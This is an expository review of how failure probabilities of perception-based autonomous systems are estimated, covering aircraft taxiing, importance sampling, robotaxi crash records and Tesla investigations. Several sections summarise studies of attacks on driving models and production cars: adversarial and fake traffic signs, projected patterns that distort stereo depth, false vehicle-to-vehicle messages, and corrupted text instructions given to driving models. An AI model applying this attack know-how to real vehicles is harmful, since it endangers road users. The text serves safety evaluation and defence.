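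An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead cannot break either limit with its first turn, but it can with its second. If the network reads the straight heading as left, the controller turns the aircraft to the right. If the network then also reads the new heading as left and places the aircraft on the centreline, the controller turns right again and exceeds the heading limit. The published probabilities put the chance of breaking the heading limit within two steps at about 1%. (This figure is worked out here from the paper's model.)

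The researchers also tested a runtime monitor that rejects suspicious images and requests another. It accepted 82% of images, and heading accuracy on those rose from 70% to 76%. The system stops after a set number of consecutive rejections. The analysis found this very unlikely, but it assumes that each new image has the same 82% chance of passing. If glare caused the first rejection, the next image will probably fail as well.

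The same assumption, that the network's errors in successive images are independent, affects the whole chain. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, partly corrected this by separating bright images from dark ones. The network read the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the probability of straying too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. Each probability is the worst case over all starts in which the aircraft is at least 90% likely to be centred and pointing straight.

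| Light in the two stretches | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled calculation chooses the lighting at random for each step, although real lighting does not change that quickly between images. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for dark conditions. The order of dark and bright conditions also matters, presumably because an aircraft that starts in the dark may already be near the edge when it reaches the bright stretch.

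Even 3% would be far too high for an aircraft in service, so these studies mainly demonstrate a method. Their results also depend on having enough images of every state. The network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the model assigns that error a probability of zero, although by the zero-failure rule the true probability could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they ignored errors that never occurred in the data and could not get beyond a horizon of four within two hours of computing.

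*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) studies the same taxiing task by calculating the set of starting positions from which the aircraft ends up off the runway, once with the vision network and once with perfect position data. The difference between the two sets, which is the network's contribution to these failures, was largest near the left and right edges of the runway, where TaxiNet is also less accurate.

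### Importance sampling

The TaxiNet analysis is exact because the model has only a few states. In a detailed simulator, positions, speeds and weather vary continuously, so testers have to sample runs, and rare failures again require enormous numbers of them. Multilevel splitting is one remedy. Another is importance sampling, in which testers deliberately run dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Each run gets a weight,

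w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the conditions x in real operation and q(x) is their probability in the test. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a car always fails when a low sun meets a wet road, never fails otherwise, and meets this combination with probability 10⁻⁵. Testers draw one run in ten from this region and the rest from ordinary operation. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁵ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. In 1,000 runs there are about 100 failures, and the estimate is

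100 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵.

Observing about 100 failures gives a relative error of roughly 10%. Ordinary sampling would need ten million runs to produce that many.

This works only if the testers know where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails in a second region, unknown to the testers, with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so that the true failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁵. The 900 ordinary runs have only a 1.8% chance of including a case from the second region. In the other 98% of tests, the testers would report 10⁻⁵ with an apparent error of 10%, although the true value is three times as high. When a test does include such a case, that single failure has a weight of about 1.1 and raises the estimate to 1.1 × 10⁻³, nearly 40 times too high. Over many tests the estimates would average to the correct value, even though almost every one of them would be wrong. Without any ordinary runs, the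 testers would never find the second region.

### A confidence bound for a cruise control and a drone

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combined importance sampling with a search for the failure region and a bound that holds even if the search misses something. They start from a set of initial conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe, and then test that set in a more realistic simulator. There are three stages:

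1. A Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model that Li and colleagues used to map weather limits, estimates where safe conditions turn into unsafe ones. The program mostly tests points near this boundary, plus some random ones, and encloses the suspected failures in a simple shape.
2. Testers draw a share α of the runs from this shape and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α).
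3. They calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from the N weighted results:

bound = Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and β is the accepted probability that the true value lies above the bound.

The first example is an adaptive cruise control that has to avoid hitting the car in front. The safe set was based on hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3, a more typical value on a motorway. In 100 million ordinary runs, 0.845% of the supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision within ten seconds. These failures lay in a thin strip along the edge of the set. As the number of runs, N, grew, the weighted bound approached the true value faster than an ordinary bound did, with a margin that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N rather than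 1/√N.

The second example is a simulated quadrotor drone that has to stay between 0.92 and 1.5 metres above the ground after the first second. Its true failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β = one in a million, the weighted method gave a bound of 0.0138, and ordinary sampling gave 0.0143. The Gaussian process missed some failures, but the ordinary runs still covered them.

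The certification company DNV, which employs one of the researchers, describes the method as a way to obtain stronger evidence when failures are rare. In both examples, though, about one run in a hundred failed, which is common enough for ordinary sampling. For much rarer failures the bound runs into a limit, because its last term does not depend on how well the search worked. Take the wet-road example with α = 0.1, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence. The estimate is 10⁻⁵, but the last term alone is 0.0096, so the bound is about 1%. The zero-failure rule would give 0.3% for 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure. To get the bound down to one in a billion, testers would need nearly ten billion runs, about three times as many as the zero-failure rule requires. (These figures follow from the formula but are not in the paper.)

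Importance sampling can estimate the probability of known kinds of failure with very few simulation runs, but it can't rule out unknown kinds with so few. If the search may have missed a failure region, only ordinary runs can put an upper bound on that region's size, and importance sampling doesn't make those runs more informative.

According to DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the simulator must also resemble the real system closely enough, and the assumed operating distribution must be appropriate. The second requirement limits the cruise-control result because the researchers treated every starting condition in the set as equally likely. The 0.845% is therefore a share of that set, not a rate per kilometre of driving.

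### Searching for likely failures

Earlier methods looked for failures without estimating their total probability. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A program controls the random elements of the simulation, such as sensor noise and the pilots' behaviour. It learns by trial and error, receiving a reward for causing a near-collision and a larger one if the events that led to it were likely. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near-collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. While the system was still under development, the testers reported to its developers the most likely sequences of events that ended in a near-collision.

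The probability of one such route is only a lower bound on the failure probability, and usually a very loose one, because a system can fail in many slightly different ways. The method is better suited to finding and ranking faults than to measuring a failure rate.

For cars, researchers have trained or optimised other road users to provoke collisions. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, tested two driving models, UniAD and VAD, on 500 recorded traffic scenes. Each model first drove through the scene among vehicles that followed their recorded paths. A prediction program then proposed 32 paths for one of those vehicles, and the platform chose the one with the highest value of

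(probability of the path) × (a factor for an early collision) × (a factor for smooth driving).

In the second run, the chosen vehicle took this path. UniAD completed 86.7% of the scenes without the hostile vehicle and 39.8% with it. VAD's completion rate fell from 80.6% to 40.8%. The failure rate therefore rose from 13% to 60% for UniAD and from 19% to 59% for VAD.

The platform picks a dangerous path in every scene, so the higher figures do not show how often these models would fail in traffic. The prediction program assigns a probability to each path, and in principle testers could use these probabilities to weight the results, as in importance sampling. They would need to run several paths per scene, and the probabilities would have to be accurate for rare manoeuvres, which are the hardest to learn from recordings.

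### Attacks on driving models and their baselines

A failure rate under attack means little without the failure rate for the same scenes with no attack. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated interference with the cameras of two driving models on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light.

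| Interference | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every image | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th image | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th image | 36 | 70 |
| Severe colour stripes in every image | 0.26 | 60 |
| Severe colour stripes in every 4th image | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe colour stripes in every 11th image | 21.6 | 100 |

Strong, continuous blur clearly disables both models. The other results are harder to interpret. Interfuser drove so cautiously on the undisturbed route that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 in three of the attacked runs. It is more likely that small differences in timing changed the traffic it met than that the attacks improved its driving. With one score per setting, testers cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of the attack. They would need many runs of each setting, including the undisturbed one.

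The score also mixes very different outcomes. Under continuous stripes, Transfuser stopped after about three metres without committing any offence and scored 0.26. Under continuous blur, it drove about 730 metres, collected penalties equivalent to a dozen collisions with vehicles, and scored 0.13. The first result is far safer.

Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, tested two models from NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, which also includes the model in the earlier noise tests. They left the images alone and corrupted the written instruction the models receive, with random capitals, scrambled words and misspellings. The closed-loop test covered 50 scenes. An attack counted as successful if the car strayed at least half a metre further from the recorded path than it had without the attack, averaged over at least four consecutive steps. The success rate depended strongly on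 that threshold:

| Extra deviation required | Alpamayo1 | Alpamayo1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1 m | 58% | 34% |
| 2 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3 m | 32% | 20% |

Collisions rose much less. Alpamayo1 had about three or four more collisions under successful attacks than in the undisturbed runs. If four of the 50 scenes went from safe to a collision, the increase would be 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 19 points. Alpamayo1.5 often left the road even without an attack, and some attacks made it do so less often. The researchers rightly do not count this as an improvement.

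Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation of the undisturbed run so that random variation in the simulator does not count as success, but subtracting a single run cannot fully remove that variation. Two undisturbed runs of the same scene may also end up half a metre apart, and one would then count as a successful attack on the other. The natural control is to run each scene twice without an attack and apply the same criterion. If 30% of those pairs met it, for example, a success rate of 48% would be far less alarming.

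The program drew one random corruption at each step and, as in those noise tests, did not search for the most harmful one. The results are therefore closer to a failure rate under random typing or transcription errors than to a measure of worst-case robustness.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, a fifth of which could send false messages about their speed, position or size. There were 66 collisions without any attack, between 60 and 105 when each of nine groups of attacks was tested separately, and 66 when all nine were combined. If collisions occurred independently, chance alone would often change a count of 66 by eight or more in either direction. Only false reports of speed and motion, which led to 105 collisions, stand out clearly from the baseline. The researchers ran one scenario with fixed random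 seeds and recommend repeating the tests with others.

They could also trace how one false message spread. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the vehicle that received the message began to move. That vehicle then truthfully reported its movement, and a third vehicle accelerated in response. A test on recorded messages would have missed the third vehicle's reaction, because the recording would not have included the true report that triggered it.

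The collision counts, including the baseline of 66 an hour, are a poor guide to real traffic because the researchers had switched off the simulator's usual check for a safe following speed in some vehicles whenever those vehicles were acting on received messages. Switching it off makes the effect of false messages easier to see.

### From the simulator to the road

Running the same model on real and simulated images is the most direct way to measure the gap between them. Geng and colleagues generated artificial versions of real street scenes and ran UniAD on both. Its object-detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37.9 on the real images and 18.5 on the artificial ones. Its score for recognising the drivable area fell only from 69.2 to 63.1. The detection score, which matters most for avoiding other vehicles, thus fell by half, although the researchers call the gap minimal on most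 measures.

They attribute the failures in their hostile-traffic tests to the traffic rather than to poor images. The comparison partly supports this, because the runs without a hostile vehicle also used artificial images. But a model that detects objects half as well may also be slower to notice a car cutting in, so the 60% failure share could be too high for real cameras. A simulator whose images are cleaner than real ones would make the share too low.

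A real vehicle can also move differently from the simulated one. In Dietrich and colleagues' cruise-control example, changing only the braking strength caused collisions in almost 1% of starts from a set where no failures were expected.

Testers can measure the combined effect by repeating simulated runs under the same conditions with a real vehicle on a test track. Any failure on the road either also occurs in the matching simulated run or is one that the simulator missed. It follows that

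P(failure on the road) ≤ P(failure in the simulator) + P(failure that the simulator misses).

Suppose testers repeat 300 randomly chosen simulated runs on a track and find no failure that the simulator missed. By the zero-failure rule, the probability of such a failure could still be as high as 1%. The upper bound on the failure probability on the road is then at least 1%, even if a billion simulated runs suggest a probability of 10⁻⁷. To support 10⁻⁷ in this way, they would need to repeat about 30 million runs on the track.

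Testers can reduce that number if they have good reason to believe the simulator is wrong only in certain conditions. In the cruise-control example, the weaker brakes mattered only near the edge of the safe set, where the cars started close together or at very different speeds. Track tests near that edge would reveal such an error much sooner than tests spread evenly over all conditions, but they would miss an unexpected error elsewhere.

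## Physical attack tests on vehicles and cameras

In a laboratory attack, the model receives the perturbed image exactly as the attacker computed it. On a road, the perturbation has to survive printing, distance, viewing angle, changing light and the camera's processing, and fool software that the attacker usually can't inspect. Physical tests include these obstacles by putting a printed sign or a projected pattern in front of a real camera and recording how the system responds.

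Many of these tests feed recordings from a real camera to a research model rather than testing a complete vehicle. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) report success rates of up to 90% on research models for patches along the edges of road signs. They used printed signs to check that the patches still work at different distances and angles. Tests on cars sold to the public are rarer, and their results vary greatly.

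### Four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on the sign recognition of four commercial car models. Some attacks were meant to hide a real sign, and others to make the car recognise a sign that wasn't there. The researchers drove at 5 mph across a rooftop car park in sunshine and ran each of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car three times.

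Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6 of 90 runs (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Papers on sign attacks often report the share of video frames in which the attack works, whereas an outsider testing a finished car can see only whether it recognised the sign during the drive.

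### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, which they think may be a major reason for the low success rate. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

Suppose there are n such moments, and the attack works at moment i with probability sᵢ, independently of the others. Then

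P(real sign stays hidden) = s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ

P(false sign is recognised) = 1 − (1 − s₁) · (1 − s₂) · … · (1 − sₙ).

A hiding attack must work at every moment, so with ten independent moments and a 90% chance at each, it succeeds on 35% of drives (0.9¹⁰). A false sign has to be recognised only once, so at the same odds it fails on one drive in ten billion. Even with a 10% chance at each moment, it is recognised on 65% of drives. Per-frame laboratory scores can therefore greatly overstate the success of hiding attacks and understate that of false signs.

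These results depend on two assumptions that outsiders can't easily check in a finished car. The first is independence, which is as doubtful for successive camera frames here as it was for Pai's airport signs. The second is that a single detection is enough. A manufacturer could require several detections in a row before the car stores a sign. The table shows how much this matters for an attack with a 90% chance per moment over ten moments. (Only the first row follows the reasoning of Wang and colleagues. The others are this reference's own calculations.)

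| Assumption | Real sign stays hidden | False sign is recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Independent moments, one detection is enough | 35% | almost 100% |
| The attack works at all ten moments or at none | 90% | 90% |
| Independent moments, three detections in a row needed | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Test speed also matters, because a slower car has more chances to detect a sign, whether hidden or false. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but only about two seconds at 30 mph. Tests at 5 mph may therefore understate how well hiding a sign works in traffic and overstate how well false signs work.

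Memory can explain only part of the low success rate. The one car without memory was never fooled, although hiding a sign from it should have been easier, and both combinations that worked were on a car with memory. The attacks most likely failed on the other cars partly because those cars' models differ from the research models the attacks were developed for.

### What three runs can show

Three runs without a success are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. The rule of three is useless for such a small number, since 3/3 is 100%, but the exact formula still applies:

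(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.63.

At 95% confidence, each of the 28 combinations that never worked could have a true success rate as high as 63%, and each of the two that always worked could have one as low as 37%.

The outcome depends almost entirely on the combination of sign, attack and car. The six successes exactly filled two combinations, which would have a chance of about one in 1.4 million if they had fallen at random among the 90 runs. If all 84 failures came from attacks with the same small chance of success, the upper bound on that chance would be about 3.5%, but the combinations clearly differ, so pooling the runs this way is not justified.

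The test therefore provides closer to 30 results than 90. With two successes in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the overall success rate is about 1% to 22%. Even that is too narrow, because the combinations share the same four cars and a few attacks. One of the four car models was vulnerable to at least one attack, but four cars are far too few to estimate what share of all models on the road are vulnerable.

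The 6.67% average is also the success rate for an attacker who picks a combination at random. Someone who can practise on the same model of car will choose an attack that works on it, and such an attack existed for one of the four models. An attacker who alters a public sign has less control, because the effect depends on which cars drive past.

### An early test on a track

The first successful test of this kind on a commercial system gave a much higher figure, with about 40% of the altered signs fooling the car. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-technology company Harman tested one car's speed-limit recognition on a track in the Negev desert. They placed altered and ordinary signs around the track and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, over several hours and in changing light.

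That figure applies to signs that had already passed a strict selection. The researchers began with about 1,500 candidates, which they showed on a television screen to a camera connected to a different classifier. They kept about 100 that fooled it from more than 90% of the viewing positions, then chose by hand which of those to print. If they had printed a hypothetical 50, 20 would have worked, or 1.3% of the original candidates. Some of the discarded candidates might also have worked, but nobody tested them by driving past.

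The success rate also depends on how the testers classify the car's reactions. Morgulis and colleagues observed four:

- The car read the original speed limit. They counted this as a failed attack.
- It read the limit that the attacker wanted, which counted as a success.
- It did not react at all. They counted this as a failed attack, because ignoring an altered sign is a legitimate defence.
- The sign recognition froze for about a minute. They had not expected this, but counted it as a success.

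A safety engineer might well classify the third reaction differently. If someone has altered a real sign, a car that ignores it has missed a speed limit, which is the outcome a hiding attack aims for.

The signs that worked did so in almost every lap, the same all-or-nothing pattern as in the car park. Once a few runs have shown that a combination of car and sign behaves consistently, further runs in the same conditions add little. Testers learn more from trying another car, another sign or different weather.

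### A newer attack on two production systems

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested only false signs. They tried posters that resemble street art or advertising on the sign recognition systems of two leading car brands. The targets were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters in front of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario. After each drive, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over into the next run.

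The cars recognised the false signs on 97% of drives. This is compatible with the 6.67% in the earlier test because the cars' memory helps false-sign attacks, the attack was new, and the tests covered only two systems and two kinds of sign, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The result does show that cars that resist older attacks may still be vulnerable to newer ones.

All of these drives took place on a sunny afternoon. The researchers tested other lighting only with a separate camera and a research model, for which they counted video frames:

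| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

They argue that the stop-sign attack could still succeed on every drive at night because of sign memory. That follows if one detection is enough, but they did not test it on the production cars.

In these tests, a person in the back seat watched the car's displays and recorded a success when the false sign appeared there. The 97% therefore measures how often the car recognized a false sign, not how often it braked unnecessarily. The researchers studied braking in the CARLA simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs but never stopped for three older kinds of false sign. With ten runs per attack, the true stopping rate could be as low as 74% for the new attack and as high as 26% for each of the old ones.

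It is also debatable whether every false recognition is an error, because people don't fully agree on what some of these posters show. When the researchers showed pictures of the attacks to 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign, as the car did, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign.

### Wrong distances from stereo cameras

Attacks can also target how a vehicle measures distance. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from how far it has shifted between them:

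distance = focal length × gap between lenses / shift.

Take a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart. A fence post that shifts by 12 pixels is 7 metres away. But if the fence has identical posts every 4 pixels, the software may match a post with its neighbour. It then measures a shift of 8 or 16 pixels, and puts the fence at 10.5 or 5.25 metres. (The numbers are invented.)

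Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can exploit this weakness with simple repeating patterns. On the commercial ZED2 camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. The errors affected conventional matching software, neural networks, and a system that combines stereo images with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

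The researchers also tested a real vehicle running a widely used autonomous-driving framework, and a half-second attack triggered emergency braking. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that, in the driving scenario, the researchers projected a pattern onto the back of another vehicle, and part of that vehicle then appeared closer. The real-vehicle tests took place at a controlled facility. The evidence for speeds of up to 40 km/h comes from simulation.

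This test goes further than the sign tests because it shows the vehicle reacting to a wrong reading. But the published distances are maxima, and a single demonstration of braking shows that the failure is possible but not how often it would occur. An obstacle that seems too close causes needless braking, which endangers the traffic behind. One that seems 20 metres farther away than it is could delay braking until it is too late, though the driving test did not demonstrate this.

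### From laboratory models to cars

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one for which it was developed. Ma and colleagues measured transfer for an older attack, SIB, by pasting its false stop signs into 1,000 street scenes. SIB succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the model its developers had used, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on seven other models, with an average of about 5%. This average is close to the overall rate on the four production cars, though that may be a coincidence. The newer attack succeeded in at least 42% of cases on every model, so poor transfer limits some attacks but does not protect models in general.

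An attack with a high average success rate can still fail at some distances. Against YOLO v4, an older detector, a printed version of the newer stop sign had a success rate of 100% within five metres but only 17% at 25 to 30 metres. In the simulated braking tests, the older signs failed mainly because the car recognised them too late to react. SIB worked well on the model it was developed for, but only within about 15 metres.

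The rest of the driving system can also compensate for a detector's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its targets more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete system, which also included tracking, planning and control.

Physical tests can also use scale models instead of real vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports a test of camouflage intended to hide vehicles from detectors. On a 1:18 scale model, the camouflage succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of detector. This success rate was lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes. A full-sized car outdoors would introduce further differences.

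Results for one car are hard to apply to another because manufacturers use different sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla, but 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars for Waymo's robotaxis. A printed false sign affects only cameras, and a robotaxi may have other ways to check what the cameras detect. Researchers know less about attacks on lidar and radar in finished vehicles. According to the review *SoK* (2026), most of those attacks assume full knowledge of the target system, while attacks without such knowledge mostly target cameras. It recommends controlled tests on tracks or with real hardware connected to a simulator.

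These tests give fairly firm evidence that a high success rate on a research model does not mean an attack will work on a production car, but that some attacks transfer almost perfectly to cars whose software the attackers have never seen. Most of the published attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed. A manufacturer can't tell whether an attack will transfer to its vehicle without testing that vehicle, preferably with attacks that experts have adapted to it.

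### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

Failures per mile also depend on how often people attempt attacks, which vehicle tests cannot measure. The probability that an attempted attack works is hard to estimate too, because it can change completely with the weather or the attacker's method.

In their survey, Gupta and Passerone describe weather, light and obstructions as factors that can amplify or mask an attack. In one example, researchers made reflective patches that disrupt sign recognition only at night, when a car's headlights shine on them. In another, researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h. Testing only in sunlight or only at night would therefore miss one of these attacks.

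Covering more conditions quickly adds driving time. Suppose testers wanted to use the zero-failure rule to show that each of the 28 combinations that never worked in the car park succeeds less than 1% of the time in sun, in cloud and in darkness. At 300 drives for each combination in each condition, they would need 25,200 drives, or 4,200 hours at ten minutes per drive. The result would still apply only to those attacks and those versions of the cars' software, and an attacker could respond with a new method.

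At least part of the problem is easier to measure for the stereo cameras. Sara Rampazzi, who led that research, points out that such errors "can also happen naturally", because fences and other regularly spaced objects form repeating patterns. Engineers could drive ordinary routes with an independent distance sensor, count how often the camera measures the distance to a fence or railing incorrectly, and calculate an error rate per mile.

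## Records from deployed vehicles

Vehicles in everyday use encounter weather, dirt and other road users in their real proportions. Dividing crashes by miles driven therefore gives a failure rate in the form safety engineers need, without assuming a distribution of perturbations. The rate describes the whole vehicle, including its backup systems and any human help. If a detector misses a stop sign but no crash follows, the miss isn't counted.

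### Miles needed to show a low death rate

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. More frequent events need far fewer miles, and more demanding questions need far more:

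| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a rate 20% below the human one is lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

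The 11 billion miles in the last row reflect the small advantage that Kalra and Paddock assumed. If driverless cars prevented 80% of deaths, about 580 million miles would give them a better than 80% chance of showing that they are safer than people. (This figure is calculated here from the Poisson distribution.)

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish a driverless car's safety by test-driving it before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that researchers may be unable to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars are on the road. The public would then face the risk while researchers were still measuring it.

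### Waymo's driverless miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

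That doesn't settle the question about deaths. The 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and a single one would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately. For other outcomes, it compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
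|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car or its human-driven counterpart | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so the difference is still large and convincing.

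Waymo is evaluating itself, but it uses crash reports it must file by law, and it has published both the data and, in peer-reviewed journals, its methods. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reached a similar conclusion from older data, covering crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 22% of the 736 relevant crash reports from all companies.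 Driverless fleets also report scrapes that most people would ignore.

The choice between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles matters as much. US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate for comparison because a fleet operator counts its own vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make its cars' crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high.

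### Conditions hidden in the average

Waymo's results come from city streets with almost no snow. They exclude freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a comparison. They also include the effect of remote staff, who can provide information when the car requests it in unusual situations.

Even for conditions the fleet does encounter, an overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 1% of the miles were in fog and the cars had ten times as many injury crashes per mile there as elsewhere. The overall rate would rise by only 9%, from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles, and would still be 81% below the human rate. But in fog, the cars would have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, well above the human average for all weather.

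To find such a weakness, researchers need to know the number of miles driven in fog as well as the number of crashes in it. Waymo records its own driving in detail, but says the public data on human driving limits its comparison with people. The human mileage figures it uses are annual averages, so it can't even adjust for the time of day.

Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, which account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't measure how many crashes involved a perception error, since they include those in which another driver hit a Waymo car.

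### Interventions by safety drivers

Crashes are rare, so some studies instead count disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system, either because the system asks or because the driver sees a problem. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and used the models to predict later disengagements.

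The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, while a dangerous error that neither car nor driver notices is not counted. Drivers may also pay less attention as the system improves, so interventions could fall faster than dangerous errors. A company that wants a better figure has an incentive to discourage its drivers from taking over.

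A falling failure rate is weak evidence about the latest software. An update can make the car worse, and a model fitted to earlier versions will not reflect the change until new failures appear in the records.

### Crash counts without mileage

US companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that they don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. For most companies, the public therefore has the number of reported crashes but not the crash rate per mile.

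*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). The record number could mean that the systems had become more dangerous, that people used them more, or that reporting had improved. It also can't be compared directly with Waymo's figures, because a Tesla driver is supposed to supervise the car and correct its errors. A crash means that both the system and the driver failed to prevent it, and a low crash rate might be due in large part to the driver.

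### Tesla's failures in glare and fog

Individual reports can still reveal a type of failure. In October 2024, after reports of four crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla's FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. The investigation then covered 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

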